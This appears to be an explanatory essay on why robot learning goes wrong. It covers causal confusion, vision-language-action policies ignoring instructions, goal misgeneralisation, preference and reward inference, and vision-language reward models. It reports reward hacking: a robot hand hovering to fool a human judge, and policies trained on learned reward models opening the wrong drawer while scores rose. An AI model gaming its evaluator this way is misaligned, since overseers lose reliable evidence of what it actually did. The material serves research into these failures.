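One symptom of causal confusion is that extra information makes the policy worse. When de Haan and colleagues added the expert's previous action to the input in several simple control tasks and video games, the policies needed many more demonstrations or failed to match the expert. Their paper also cites driving results by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that was given the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better on recordings not used in training than a policy without that information. But when it drove, it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and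 had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average). The collision counts varied a lot, so the difference in distance is the firmer result. Testing the policy on more recordings would not have revealed the problem, because the expert was still driving in those.

The proposed remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset by intervening. One method is to ask the expert what to do in the situations where versions of the network using different subsets disagree most. The other is to let those versions act and compare their scores. In a car, some versions would drive badly, so the second method would need a simulator or a very quiet road.

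### Does a robot follow the instruction?

Modern vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction for what to do, but a policy can learn to rely on a cue that happened to accompany the instruction instead of the instruction itself. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, using a policy called $\pi_0$ on a physical robot. They trained it further on two sets of recordings. The camera was always in position A and the instruction was always C in one set, while the other always had camera position B and instruction D. When the researchers gave instruction D with the camera in position A, the robot carried out C.

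The large datasets used to train these policies tend to create such cues. Open X-Embodiment, the best-known open collection, has over a million recordings, but it combines many smaller datasets that different groups collected with their own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing and colleagues calculate how much the camera position would reveal about the task in a mixture of two equally large datasets that share neither:

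$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

$\bar{I}$ runs from 0, when the camera position reveals nothing about the task, to 1, when it reveals the task completely. $C$ is the total variety of camera positions and tasks within the two datasets, in bits. With one position and one task in each dataset, $C$ is 0 and $\bar{I}$ is 1. With four equally common positions and four equally common tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and $\bar{I}$ falls to 1/3. If both datasets use the same positions and tasks equally often, $\bar{I}$ falls to 0. More recordings of the same kind would not change these values.

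Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, measured the effect in simulation. They tested three policies that had learned LIBERO, a standard set of robot-arm tasks. They first ran the original tasks with and without the instruction, then kept the scenes but asked for a different task that the arm could do there. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each policy succeeded.

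| Policy | Original task, with instruction | Original task, no instruction | New instruction: did the new task | New instruction: did the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| $\pi_0$ | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The last column is the best evidence of competence, because it shows that in most trials OpenVLA-OFT ignored the new instruction and skilfully completed a task nobody had asked for. The policies do use language when the scene alone doesn't identify the task. In the one group of LIBERO tasks that all take place in the same scene, removing the instruction cut every policy's success to about 10 per cent or less. Where the scene does identify the task, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions. *LangForce* (2026) found the same on 24 simulated household tasks, where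 a policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time, against 47.8 per cent for one trained with them.

Fang and colleagues also tested $\pi_{0.5}$ on a physical arm. For most scenes they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and one demonstration of each of two others. In a scene with three identical white cups in a row, most of the demonstrations used the middle one. When asked for the left or right cup, the robot touched the correct one in only 20 and 30 per cent of trials respectively. Because the cups were identical, a lack of grasping skill is unlikely to explain the failures. But there were only ten trials per instruction, and one demonstration is not much to learn from. On four of the tasks with a single demonstration, adding a second raised total successes from 8 to 22 out of 40, which suggests that a little more data can reduce the bias once someone knows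 about it.

A robot can also respond to the instruction but ignore where the requested object is. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, swapped the positions of the requested object and another one in simulation and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five of six policies almost always closed it where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, usually did too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

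To find out what was guiding the arm, the researchers kept the scene the same but asked for a different object. Three policies went to the location of the scene's original task, so they were following the scene. The other three, $\pi_{0.5}$ and two relatives, mostly went to where the newly requested object had been in training. They had learned to associate a word like "butter" with a location. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar association between the word "red" and a downward movement, which caused problems when the red object was at the top.

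Zhang and colleagues then examined how the instruction affects actions within $\pi_{0.5}$. It can do so directly, or through the image, where the object's name draws attention to the matching part of the picture. By a stricter count, the unaltered policy reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. The policy could often locate the object, and this did influence the arm, but the remembered place usually had more influence. With the direct route blocked, the policy still reached objects in their familiar places in 199 of 200 trials, so ordinary tests would never have shown that this route was doing harm.

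The researchers used this finding to correct the policy while it ran, strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one. Task success with moved objects rose from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent without retraining. Fang and colleagues had proposed a simpler correction, which compares the actions predicted with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. It helped their physical robot, but it also strengthens any unwanted behaviour that the instruction triggers. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot reached for a moved can of soup 5 times out of 50, down from 21. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which stood where the soup had been.

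Even a robot that picks the right object may ignore the rest of the instruction. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes doing a task from following instructions about how to do it, and finds that current policies are consistently limited at the second, including some designed to follow instructions better. It suggests that the cause is the training data, in which each recording usually has one instruction that describes only the task. A robot trained this way might put the medicine in the right cupboard but ignore "slowly, the baby is on the floor".

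### Telling the causes apart

Specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and poor training can look alike from outside. Langosco and colleagues distinguish them by how well the system scores on the reward used in training. The arm that flipped its Lego brick scored almost as well as one that stacked it, while the CoinRun character that ran past the coin scored nothing.

| Cause | Score on the specified objective | Behaviour |
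|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | High | Competent |
| Goal misgeneralisation | High in training, low in the new setting | Competent, but aimed at something else |
| Poor training or missing skill | Low | Usually incompetent |

There may be no reward to compute for robots that learn by imitation, so an investigator has to check whether the robot did what was asked and, if not, whether it did some other recognisable task well. The last two columns of Fang and colleagues' results are this kind of check.

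*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) uses a teaching example to show that competence can be misleading. A learner starts in one corner of a five-by-five grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner, eight steps away. It loses 0.1 points for each earlier step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. Two pits, each four steps from the start, end the attempt. The learner normally loses 10 points for entering one, but students can change this reward. The learner walks into a pit whether they set it to +5 or +20.

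The reasons are opposite. Walking to the goal is worth

$$0.95^7 \times 10 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + \dots + 0.95^6) = 6.38.$$

If a pit pays $P$, walking into it is worth

$$0.95^3 P - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) = 0.857P - 0.285.$$

At $P = 5$ the pit is worth about 4.0, so the goal is the better choice under the reward as written. The learner misses the goal because the pit is closer and ends the attempt before it can discover what lies beyond. At $P = 20$ the pit is worth 16.86, so the reward is badly written and walking into the pit is the best policy under it. The two routes are worth the same at $P = 7.774$. Jueng ran each version ten times with different random seeds, and the learner ended in a pit every time. He says he first mistook the +5 case for reward hacking.

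Neither version is goal misgeneralisation, because nothing changed between training and use. A designer could produce it by restoring the penalty for pits, keeping the goal in the same corner throughout training, and moving it afterwards. A learner that could see the goal but had learned to head for the corner would walk there competently and receive no reward.

So a low score has to mean low compared with what was possible. In a tiny grid, a computer can calculate the best policy exactly. Nobody can do that for a kitchen, but the designers can still work out by hand the reward for the intended behaviour and for the behaviour they saw. If the intended behaviour would have scored higher in the training rooms, the reward is probably not the problem, and the robot needs more or better training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a system may also have both problems,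 learning from a flawed objective and then generalising badly. A tidying robot rewarded only for a clear floor might also learn to clear only floors that look like those in its training rooms.

### Is this only distribution shift under a new name?

Machine-learning researchers have long known that systems fail when conditions change, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the research paper behind DeepMind's account, calls the problem a specific form of this robustness failure. The case for giving it a separate name is that failures in which the system still acts competently have different consequences from other robustness failures and may need different remedies.

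Langosco and colleagues argue that an incompetent system risks only accidents, whereas one that capably pursues a wrong goal can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad states. This understates the danger of clumsy robots, such as the falling humanoid. A stronger reason to distinguish the two failures is that they need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what is worth achieving. Improving the model of the world helps a policy that fails through incompetence, but it makes a policy with the wrong goal better at reaching that goal. For example, a more accurate map of the house helps a robot that gets lost, but it also helps a robot that aims to put medicine in the wrong cupboard get it there faster.

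One could also argue that the objective in these cases was never right. If the training environment counts as part of the specification, as Krakovna and colleagues suggest, then a coin that is always in the same place is a specification error. The boundary is not sharp and depends partly on definition. The difference still matters in practice, because the designers should change the training levels rather than the reward formula.

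It is less clear that "goal" is the right word. When Langosco and colleagues let their CoinRun character pass through the wall at the end of the level, it kept going right in all 114 trials, although the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to standing at the wall. No single goal explains both results. Robot arms may be even less goal-directed. In a further test by Zhang and colleagues, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached every object that had been moved by less than 20 centimetres, but only 24 per cent of those moved by more than 30. The researchers suggest that such policies may recall a familiar movement and use vision only to adjust it. That looks more like a habit than a goal, though either can leave the robot's owner with the wrong object.

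Nobody knows how often this happens in ordinary use. In an online discussion of DeepMind's examples, *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, one participant concluded that systems that misgeneralise in weird circumstances can stay surprisingly competent, but usually do not. Another agreed about present systems but expected this to change as they become more capable. In the robot experiments since then, some policies competently did the wrong thing in most trials, after changes as ordinary as swapping two groceries. But the researchers chose those changes to separate the instruction from what usually accompanies it, and most of the trials were simulated.

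## Can a robot learn what people want from their choices and corrections?

A designer who cannot write down what "tidy" means can still recognise a tidy room, tidy the room herself, or push the robot's arm away when it reaches for the wrong cupboard. Each of these actions is evidence about the behaviour she intends. Researchers have developed ways to use this evidence to infer an objective under which her choices make sense, then train the robot to pursue it.

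Inferring what people want from their choices and corrections always depends on an assumption about how people choose. If that assumption is wrong, a robot can learn the wrong objective even when people answer honestly.

### Choosing between two clips

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward. A person watched two clips of a robot, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict these choices by assigning a reward to each moment of a clip. At the same time, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trained the robot's policy to earn as much predicted reward as possible, and the robot's behaviour provided new clips to compare.

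The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. If they are equal, it is 50 per cent. A lead of 1 raises it to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

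The formula assumes that people make fewer mistakes as the difference between the clips grows. But people sometimes press the wrong button even when the choice is easy, so Christiano and colleagues assume a 10 per cent chance that any answer is random. A lead of 3 then gives a probability of 91 per cent, and no lead can raise it above 95 per cent.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons per task nearly matched training on the true reward. The results with human answers come from a single run of each task, so they are less certain than the averages over five runs with computer-generated answers. The method also worked for behaviour without an existing reward. A one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), researchers spent two hours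 writing a reward for the same trick by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant.

People have to keep giving feedback as the robot learns, because its changing policy reaches situations that nobody has compared yet, where the reward model can be badly wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured just part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

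### What the judge cannot see

OpenAI describes a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. A person judged its attempts from video, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The person couldn't judge depth well enough from the video to tell the difference. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

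The hand behaved like the arm that flipped its Lego brick, except that its reward came from a person's judgement instead of a formula. If hovering and grasping look equally good on screen, the reward model learns to reward them equally, and hovering is much easier. The Bradley-Terry formula treats errors as random, but a person who mistakes hovering for grasping makes the same error every time, so a thousand more comparisons would only strengthen the wrong reward. A reward model that judges camera images directly can have the same blind spot.

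The white lines worked because the researchers already knew what the person was missing, but some things never show up in a clip. The standard versions of Christiano and colleagues' robot tasks penalise large torques, the turning forces at the joints. The researchers removed this penalty because people cannot see torques. That was sensible for a simulated test, but on a physical robot, people might prefer a movement that looks smooth but slowly wrecks the motors, much as the fusion controller kept its plasma stable while straining the machine.

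### Demonstrations and corrections

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the objective from what a person does. The usual assumption is that people tend to choose behaviour they value more, but not every time. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use a general formula that covers many kinds of feedback. For a demonstration it is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r_\theta(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r_\theta(c')}}.$$

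Here $c$ is what the person did, and $C$ is her choice set, everything she could have done. Her objective is $\theta$, and $r_\theta(c)$ is the reward it gives to $c$. $\beta$ describes how reliably she chooses the best option. When $\beta$ is 0 she chooses at random, and when it is large she almost always chooses the best option. The robot starts with a probability for each possible objective and raises the probability of those that make her choice likely.

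With two clips in $C$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The general formula also applies to corrections. If the owner pushes the robot's arm away from a glass of water, $C$ contains the corrections she could have made, and the robot looks for objectives under which this push was a good choice.

One behaviour usually fits many objectives. Suppose a robot watches its owner carry a full cup of coffee around a rug. She may want to keep coffee off the rug, she may not like anyone walking on it, or she may be avoiding a loose edge. She would take the same path in all three cases, so watching her take it again would not show the robot which objective she has. The difference matters when the robot carries a dry plate, because it could then cross the rug only if she was trying to keep coffee off it.

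If the robot assumes only that its owner behaves perfectly, her behaviour fits even an objective that rewards everything equally, because no behaviour is a mistake under that objective. The formula above makes this objective unlikely after a few consistent demonstrations, since someone who valued everything equally would choose at random. Other ambiguities remain no matter how many demonstrations she gives. The potential-based rewards described earlier add the same total to every route between two points (when $\gamma$ is 1), so the robot cannot tell from her choice of route whether they are part of her objective. This ambiguity is harmless. The uncertainty about the rug does matter, but she could reduce it by also carrying a dry plate.

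People also find it hard to demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike their own, as Christiano and colleagues point out, but they may still be able to say which of two clips looks better.

### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to reward functions. A designer writes a reward function with a particular environment in mind, so it is good evidence of what she wants there but weaker evidence of what she would want elsewhere.

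In one example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that has to reach a target. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot is used, it meets lava, which Alice never considered. Her reward doesn't give lava a sensible value, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight in.

Write $\tilde w$ for the weights Alice wrote down, $w^*$ for the weights that express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ for the training environment. For any path $\xi$, let $\phi(\xi)$ count its features, such as the number of grass squares. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is then

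$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \,\middle|\, \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right).$$

The expression in square brackets is how good the robot's training behaviour would be by Alice's true standards if it followed the reward she wrote. She is therefore more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, and $\beta$ now describes how skilled she is at writing them. The robot infers from the reward it received which objectives she might have had.

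The training environment contains no lava, so the lava count is zero on every path and the weight on lava drops out of the formula. The robot would have behaved the same way in training whether that weight was negative, zero or positive. It therefore cannot infer from Alice's reward how she values lava.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the detour takes 8 steps. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava.

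| Value of a lava square | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the direct route, as if lava were known to be harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot plan for the worst case, so it takes the detour.

The same caution loses the robot 4 points whenever the unfamiliar ground turns out to be harmless, and 14 whenever it is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. New things regularly appear in homes, so a tidying robot this cautious might leave every unfamiliar toy on the floor.

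Worst-case planning also needs a baseline for comparison. If standing still scores zero under every possible objective, an uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is safe for a vacuum cleaner but not for a car on a motorway. In the researchers' tests, typical behaviour in training worked best as the baseline, though they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

They tested the method only in grid worlds. About 5 per cent of each test map was lava, and the cautious robot entered it less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to work from 50 raw sensor values per square. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that had to label every square as dirt, grass or target. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings for every square in training but different readings for lava, which looked like the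 target to one and like grass to the other. The cautious robot went to a target that registered as one on both sensors. This caution could also help with goal misgeneralisation.

The method can find only objectives that its designers included among the possibilities. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used weighted sums of features, and they do not expect good results if no such sum comes close to what the person wants. They also assume that a designer's mistakes are more or less random, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

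Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, object that there may be no single true reward to find. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, and its supervisor has confused the safe one with the unsafe one. Any reward that looks right to her makes the robot press the wrong switch. But the example seems to depend on rewarding the press itself. If she could reward arriving in the safe state, the same reward would work whether or not she was right about the switches. Their objection is more convincing when a false belief makes someone leave out a requirement, as when an owner doesn't tell her robot to stay off the table because she thinks it cannot jump onto it.

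Mechergui and Sreedharan propose asking the person directly whether the robot has to visit or avoid particular states. In small grid worlds this took between 1 and 15 questions on average, depending on the map, and it satisfied the person's expectations more reliably than a version of inverse reward design. But they had removed the probabilistic inference from that version to save computing time, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original method. Their own method also requires advance knowledge of how the person pictures the robot's world.

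### A robot that stays uncertain

Stuart Russell, who helped develop inverse reward design, has made a broader proposal based on uncertainty. He thinks a robot should aim to satisfy human preferences, start out unsure what they are, and treat what people do as evidence of those preferences.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) turns this idea into a game between a person and a robot. Researchers now often call this an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but it depends on an objective $\theta$ that only the person knows. At the start, both know how probable each possible objective is. Because they share the reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, so the designers do not have to reward teaching or learning separately.

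*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) describes this as an incentive for the person to behave informatively. An owner who just wants to put the medicine away walks straight to its cupboard, which may also be the nearest one. If she is teaching the robot, she does better to start beside a different cupboard and walk past it, so that the robot can tell she is choosing the proper cupboard and not just the nearest. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that the person did teach in the solutions they computed, and that the robot obtained more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

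A robot in an assistance game also has a reason to ask before it acts. Suppose it finds some papers on the table and is 90 per cent sure they are rubbish. Throwing out rubbish is worth 5 points to the owner, throwing out something she needs costs 30, and being asked costs her half a point. Throwing the papers out without asking is worth

$$0.9 \times 5 - 0.1 \times 30 = 1.5,$$

while asking first is worth $0.9 \times 5 - 0.5 = 4$. The robot does better by asking. It should also stop if the owner reaches for the off switch, because this is evidence that it is about to do something she doesn't want. A robot that maximises a fixed score has no such reason to stop.

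This protection weakens as the robot becomes more confident. Once it is more than about 98.3 per cent sure that the papers are rubbish, the expected loss from a mistake is less than half a point, so it stops asking. That is sensible if its probabilities are accurate. But if its model of its owner's behaviour is wrong, further evidence can make it confident and mistaken, and it may then explain away her attempt to stop it. Mechergui and Sreedharan briefly raise a version of this objection, that the robot's estimate of the human reward may be incorrect or incomplete.

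Another objection is that assistance games are hard to solve. The original method had to consider every combination of actions the person might take under the different possible objectives. With 5 possible actions and 10 possible objectives, there are $5^{10}$ combinations, or nearly 10 million, for a single step. Malik and colleagues reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and no longer had to assume that people are perfectly rational, although the robot still needs some model of how people behave.

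The basic game also has only one person, whereas a home may contain several people who want different things. It gives no guidance on how to weigh the owner's convenience against a guest's privacy. It also treats the person's objective as fixed, but a robot might change what people want, like the directions system that nudges its drivers. An assistance game could still be useful for tasks such as sorting socks, despite both problems.

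### When the robot is wrong about the alternatives

Freedman and colleagues study a mistake that can affect all these methods, in which the robot is wrong about a person's choice set, the options she is choosing between. In their example, a robot watches a shopper buy an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. The shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts, but she has not noticed it. A robot that assumes she considered both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts, even though her choice was reasonable given what she had noticed.

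In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of the truth. Suppose an owner shows her robot how to carry hot soup past a child. Because of the furniture, she can pass either half a metre or one metre away, and she chooses one metre. The robot wrongly assumes that she could have chosen one, two or three metres, so it infers that she wanted to pass as close to the child as possible.

To keep the arithmetic simple, let there be two possible objectives. One gives a point for every metre of distance from the child, and the other takes a point away for every metre. They start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 1. Under the objective that favours distance, the formula gives her choice a probability of

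$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1}+e^{2}+e^{3}} = 0.09.$$

Under the objective that favours closeness, it is

$$\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-2}+e^{-3}} = 0.67.$$

The robot therefore calculates an 88 per cent probability that she wants it to pass close to the child. If she gives the demonstration twice more to make sure the robot has understood, this rises to 99.8 per cent. With the correct choice set, the robot would have calculated from her first demonstration a 62 per cent probability that she wanted it to keep its distance.

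Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four small grid worlds with simulated people. The robot had to reach a goal worth 2 points, with lava in the way. In the class of mistakes that includes the soup example, the robot wrongly assumed that the person could choose the best option, and it did not know about some of the options the person did have. The median loss in this class was zero, but the average was 2.06 points and the worst was 24.7. In the two most similar classes, the average loss was at most 0.23 and the worst was 1.6. Because the robot usually behaved as well as it would have with the right choice set, an engineer who ran only a few tests could easily miss the problem.

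The choice sets in these tests were random, so they do not show how often real people would cause such losses. Freedman and colleagues also tested a more natural mistake. Their simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people tend to do when they hear the word "goal". The robot assumed she had also considered a path that stayed out of the lava but never reached the goal. This small difference made the robot learn a badly wrong objective, and it lost 0.67 points as a result.

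Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume too many alternatives rather than too few. In the soup example, adding the half-metre option to the robot's list lowers its confidence in the wrong objective from 88 to 79 per cent after one demonstration, but the robot still favours that objective. A more direct remedy is to ask the person what she could have done. If she does something the robot had treated as impossible, its choice set is clearly wrong, and they recommend that it fall back on a safe default behaviour.

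### Ten questions about a knife, a cat and a stove

People who teach a robot pay more attention to some parts of a task than to others. Someone who shows it how to carry a knife across a kitchen may keep the knife well away from the stove but forget about the cat. The robot may then take the knife's distance from the cat as evidence of what she wants, even though she wasn't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, try to correct this with a few well-chosen questions.

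The reward is again a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the cat. Software uses the variation in the demonstrations to estimate which features the teacher neglected, and a language model picks out those that don't matter for the task, such as the distance to a Rubik's cube. The method keeps only what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features. It then shows the person pairs of movements that differ mainly in the neglected features and asks which she prefers. The standard method also keeps the misleading evidence about the neglected features, so it has to use its first questions to correct for it.

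Only a small part of the kitchen study involved a physical robot. The researchers generated all the candidate movements in a simulated kitchen and learned the rewards offline. They ran the movements ranked highest after ten questions on a real Franka arm holding a knife. With the new method, the arm stayed away from the cat and the stove and kept the blade pointed away from the cat, whichever feature the demonstrations had neglected. With the standard method, it carried the knife substantially closer to the cat if the demonstrations had neglected the cat, and closer to the stove if they had neglected the stove. When they had neglected only the direction of the blade, the two methods looked similar.

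The hardware results show that rewards learned in simulation can produce sensible movements on a real arm. But they cover only a few movements in one kitchen, compared by eye, and they do not test whether people can teach a physical robot this way. The reward also uses distance from the centre of the cooktop as a proxy for distance from the stove, so the arm can pass close to the stove's edge and still appear to be at a safe distance.

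The numerical evidence comes from simulation. In two other simulated tasks, with 20 combinations of neglected features, the new method scored 13.0 per cent higher than the standard one after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. Merker and colleagues also asked 12 people to compare simulated movements of an arm carrying coffee. The new method recovered the intended reward better, as did telling people which feature to concentrate on, and combining the two worked best. However, the researchers had told the participants what the robot should achieve, and a simulated teacher had supplied the flawed demonstrations.

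Telling people where to look can also backfire. In the simulations with one neglected feature, scores rose over the first few questions and then fell, because the answers no longer contained information about how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the coffee study was unsure how much weight to give it.

Answering questions is less physically demanding than correcting the robot by hand. Merker and colleagues compared their participants with 12 people who had physically guided a robot arm in an earlier study. On a scale from 0 to 100, physical demand averaged 3.8 for answering questions and 31.7 for guiding the arm. Overall workload was also lower for answering questions, but the difference was not statistically significant.

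The software can ask only about features on its list. The kitchen list had six, and none was the distance to a person. The reward would not account for a child who walked in, so the robot would not ask about her.

People also need to see bad movements to reject them. Merker and colleagues showed the coffee clips in simulation because running arbitrary movements on a real arm would be unsafe. A safety filter would have prevented dangerous movements, but people would then have seen only acceptable behaviour. Reward models trained on such data give too much reward to behaviour people would reject.

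## Can a pretrained model judge whether the robot did the right thing?

Christiano and colleagues needed about 700 human comparisons to teach a robot one task, which is too many if a household robot has hundreds of jobs to learn. Many researchers now replace the human judge with a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on huge numbers of images and texts. The model receives camera images of the robot's attempt and an instruction such as "place the mug in the sink", and returns a score used as the reward.

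Nobody has to write a formula for mugs or sinks, because the model's training data included many examples of both. Researchers also hope the model has learned some of what people leave unsaid, such as that tidying a room doesn't include pushing things under the sofa.

### Training a model to score robots

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models on recordings of real robots. The models score a whole attempt from 1 (nothing relevant to the goal has changed) to 5 (the result satisfies every requirement). Most available recordings show successes, and a model cannot learn from those what failure looks like, so the researchers paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not carried out. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot might earn partial credit for an instruction to put the pepper on a shelf, because the robot did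 move the pepper. They also cut successful videos short. Training without these artificial failures raised the smaller model's average error on their benchmark from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

The larger model, RoboReward 8B, had the lowest average error of 22 models (0.67 points), though the benchmark came from the same sources as its training data. GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.69. Lee and colleagues then trained a physical robot arm on two unfamiliar tasks, using three sources of reward. Each entry in the table is the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded.

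| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google model built for reasoning about the physical world, yet it barely helped with the monkey. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy on recordings correlated at 0.83 with the success of the policies trained on it. They concluded that this accuracy is a good guide to how useful a reward model will be.

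In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, including many failures. For an expert demonstration of $T$ frames, the model learns to predict that progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$, so the halfway frame counts as half done. This is a rough proxy, since a robot may spend most of its time reaching for an object and only the last second grasping it. Failures have no such label, so the model learns from them by picking the better of two videos. Liang and colleagues also played parts of successful videos backwards, so that undoing work would lower the score.

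With Robometer as the reward, a physical arm's success rate on one task rose from 20 to 85 per cent in under 45 minutes of training. People only had to reset the scene between attempts. With the smaller RoboReward model, the success rate reached 55 per cent, because that model often gave the top score when the arm picked up the wrong object. This ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

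High scores for failed attempts are a common problem with these models. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained only on the scores of a vision-language model with no extra training for the job. The scores rose, but the policy never completed the task. *VLAW* (2026) reports that its reward model answered "yes" too readily when asked whether an attempt had succeeded. Accepting a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives in a sample of 40 attempts. A stricter cut-off helps if the model gives "yes" a lower probability for failed attempts than for successful ones.

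### Opening the wrong drawer

Before engineers trust a reward model, they usually check that it scores successes above failures and that the robot succeeds more often as training goes on. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026, preprint) reports training runs that passed both checks while the robot opened the wrong drawer more and more often.

The task uses a simulated cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. The instruction is "open the middle drawer", and an attempt succeeds if that drawer ends up at least 54 millimetres open. Luo and colleagues count a wrong-object failure if the attempt fails and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. They take the drawer positions from the simulator, so their measurements don't depend on the reward model.

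They started with a policy trained on demonstrations. It succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 per cent, and most of the remaining attempts made little progress. Each training run then gave this policy 5,040 practice attempts with one kind of reward. As a control, some runs used the simulator's measure of how far the middle drawer had opened as the reward. The table shows the changes in percentage points, measured on 512 test attempts per trained policy.

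| Reward during training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All five Robometer runs raised both rates. The small rise in wrong-object failures under true completion is within its 3.6-point margin of error. The starting policy, the task and the learning algorithm were the same throughout, so the reward must have caused the difference. When Luo and colleagues repeated the comparison with three more runs of each kind, Robometer again produced more wrong-object failures.

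The published recipe ends an attempt when Robometer's estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related experiment on the same task, 89 per cent of wrong-object failures passed this threshold but only 73 per cent of successes did, so a stricter cut-off would not have separated the failures from the successes.

In a second study with a different starting policy and cabinet position, Robometer training mostly made the robot better at opening drawers, whether or not they were the right ones. The researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had first failed for reasons other than acting on the wrong object, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes turned into wrong-object failures.

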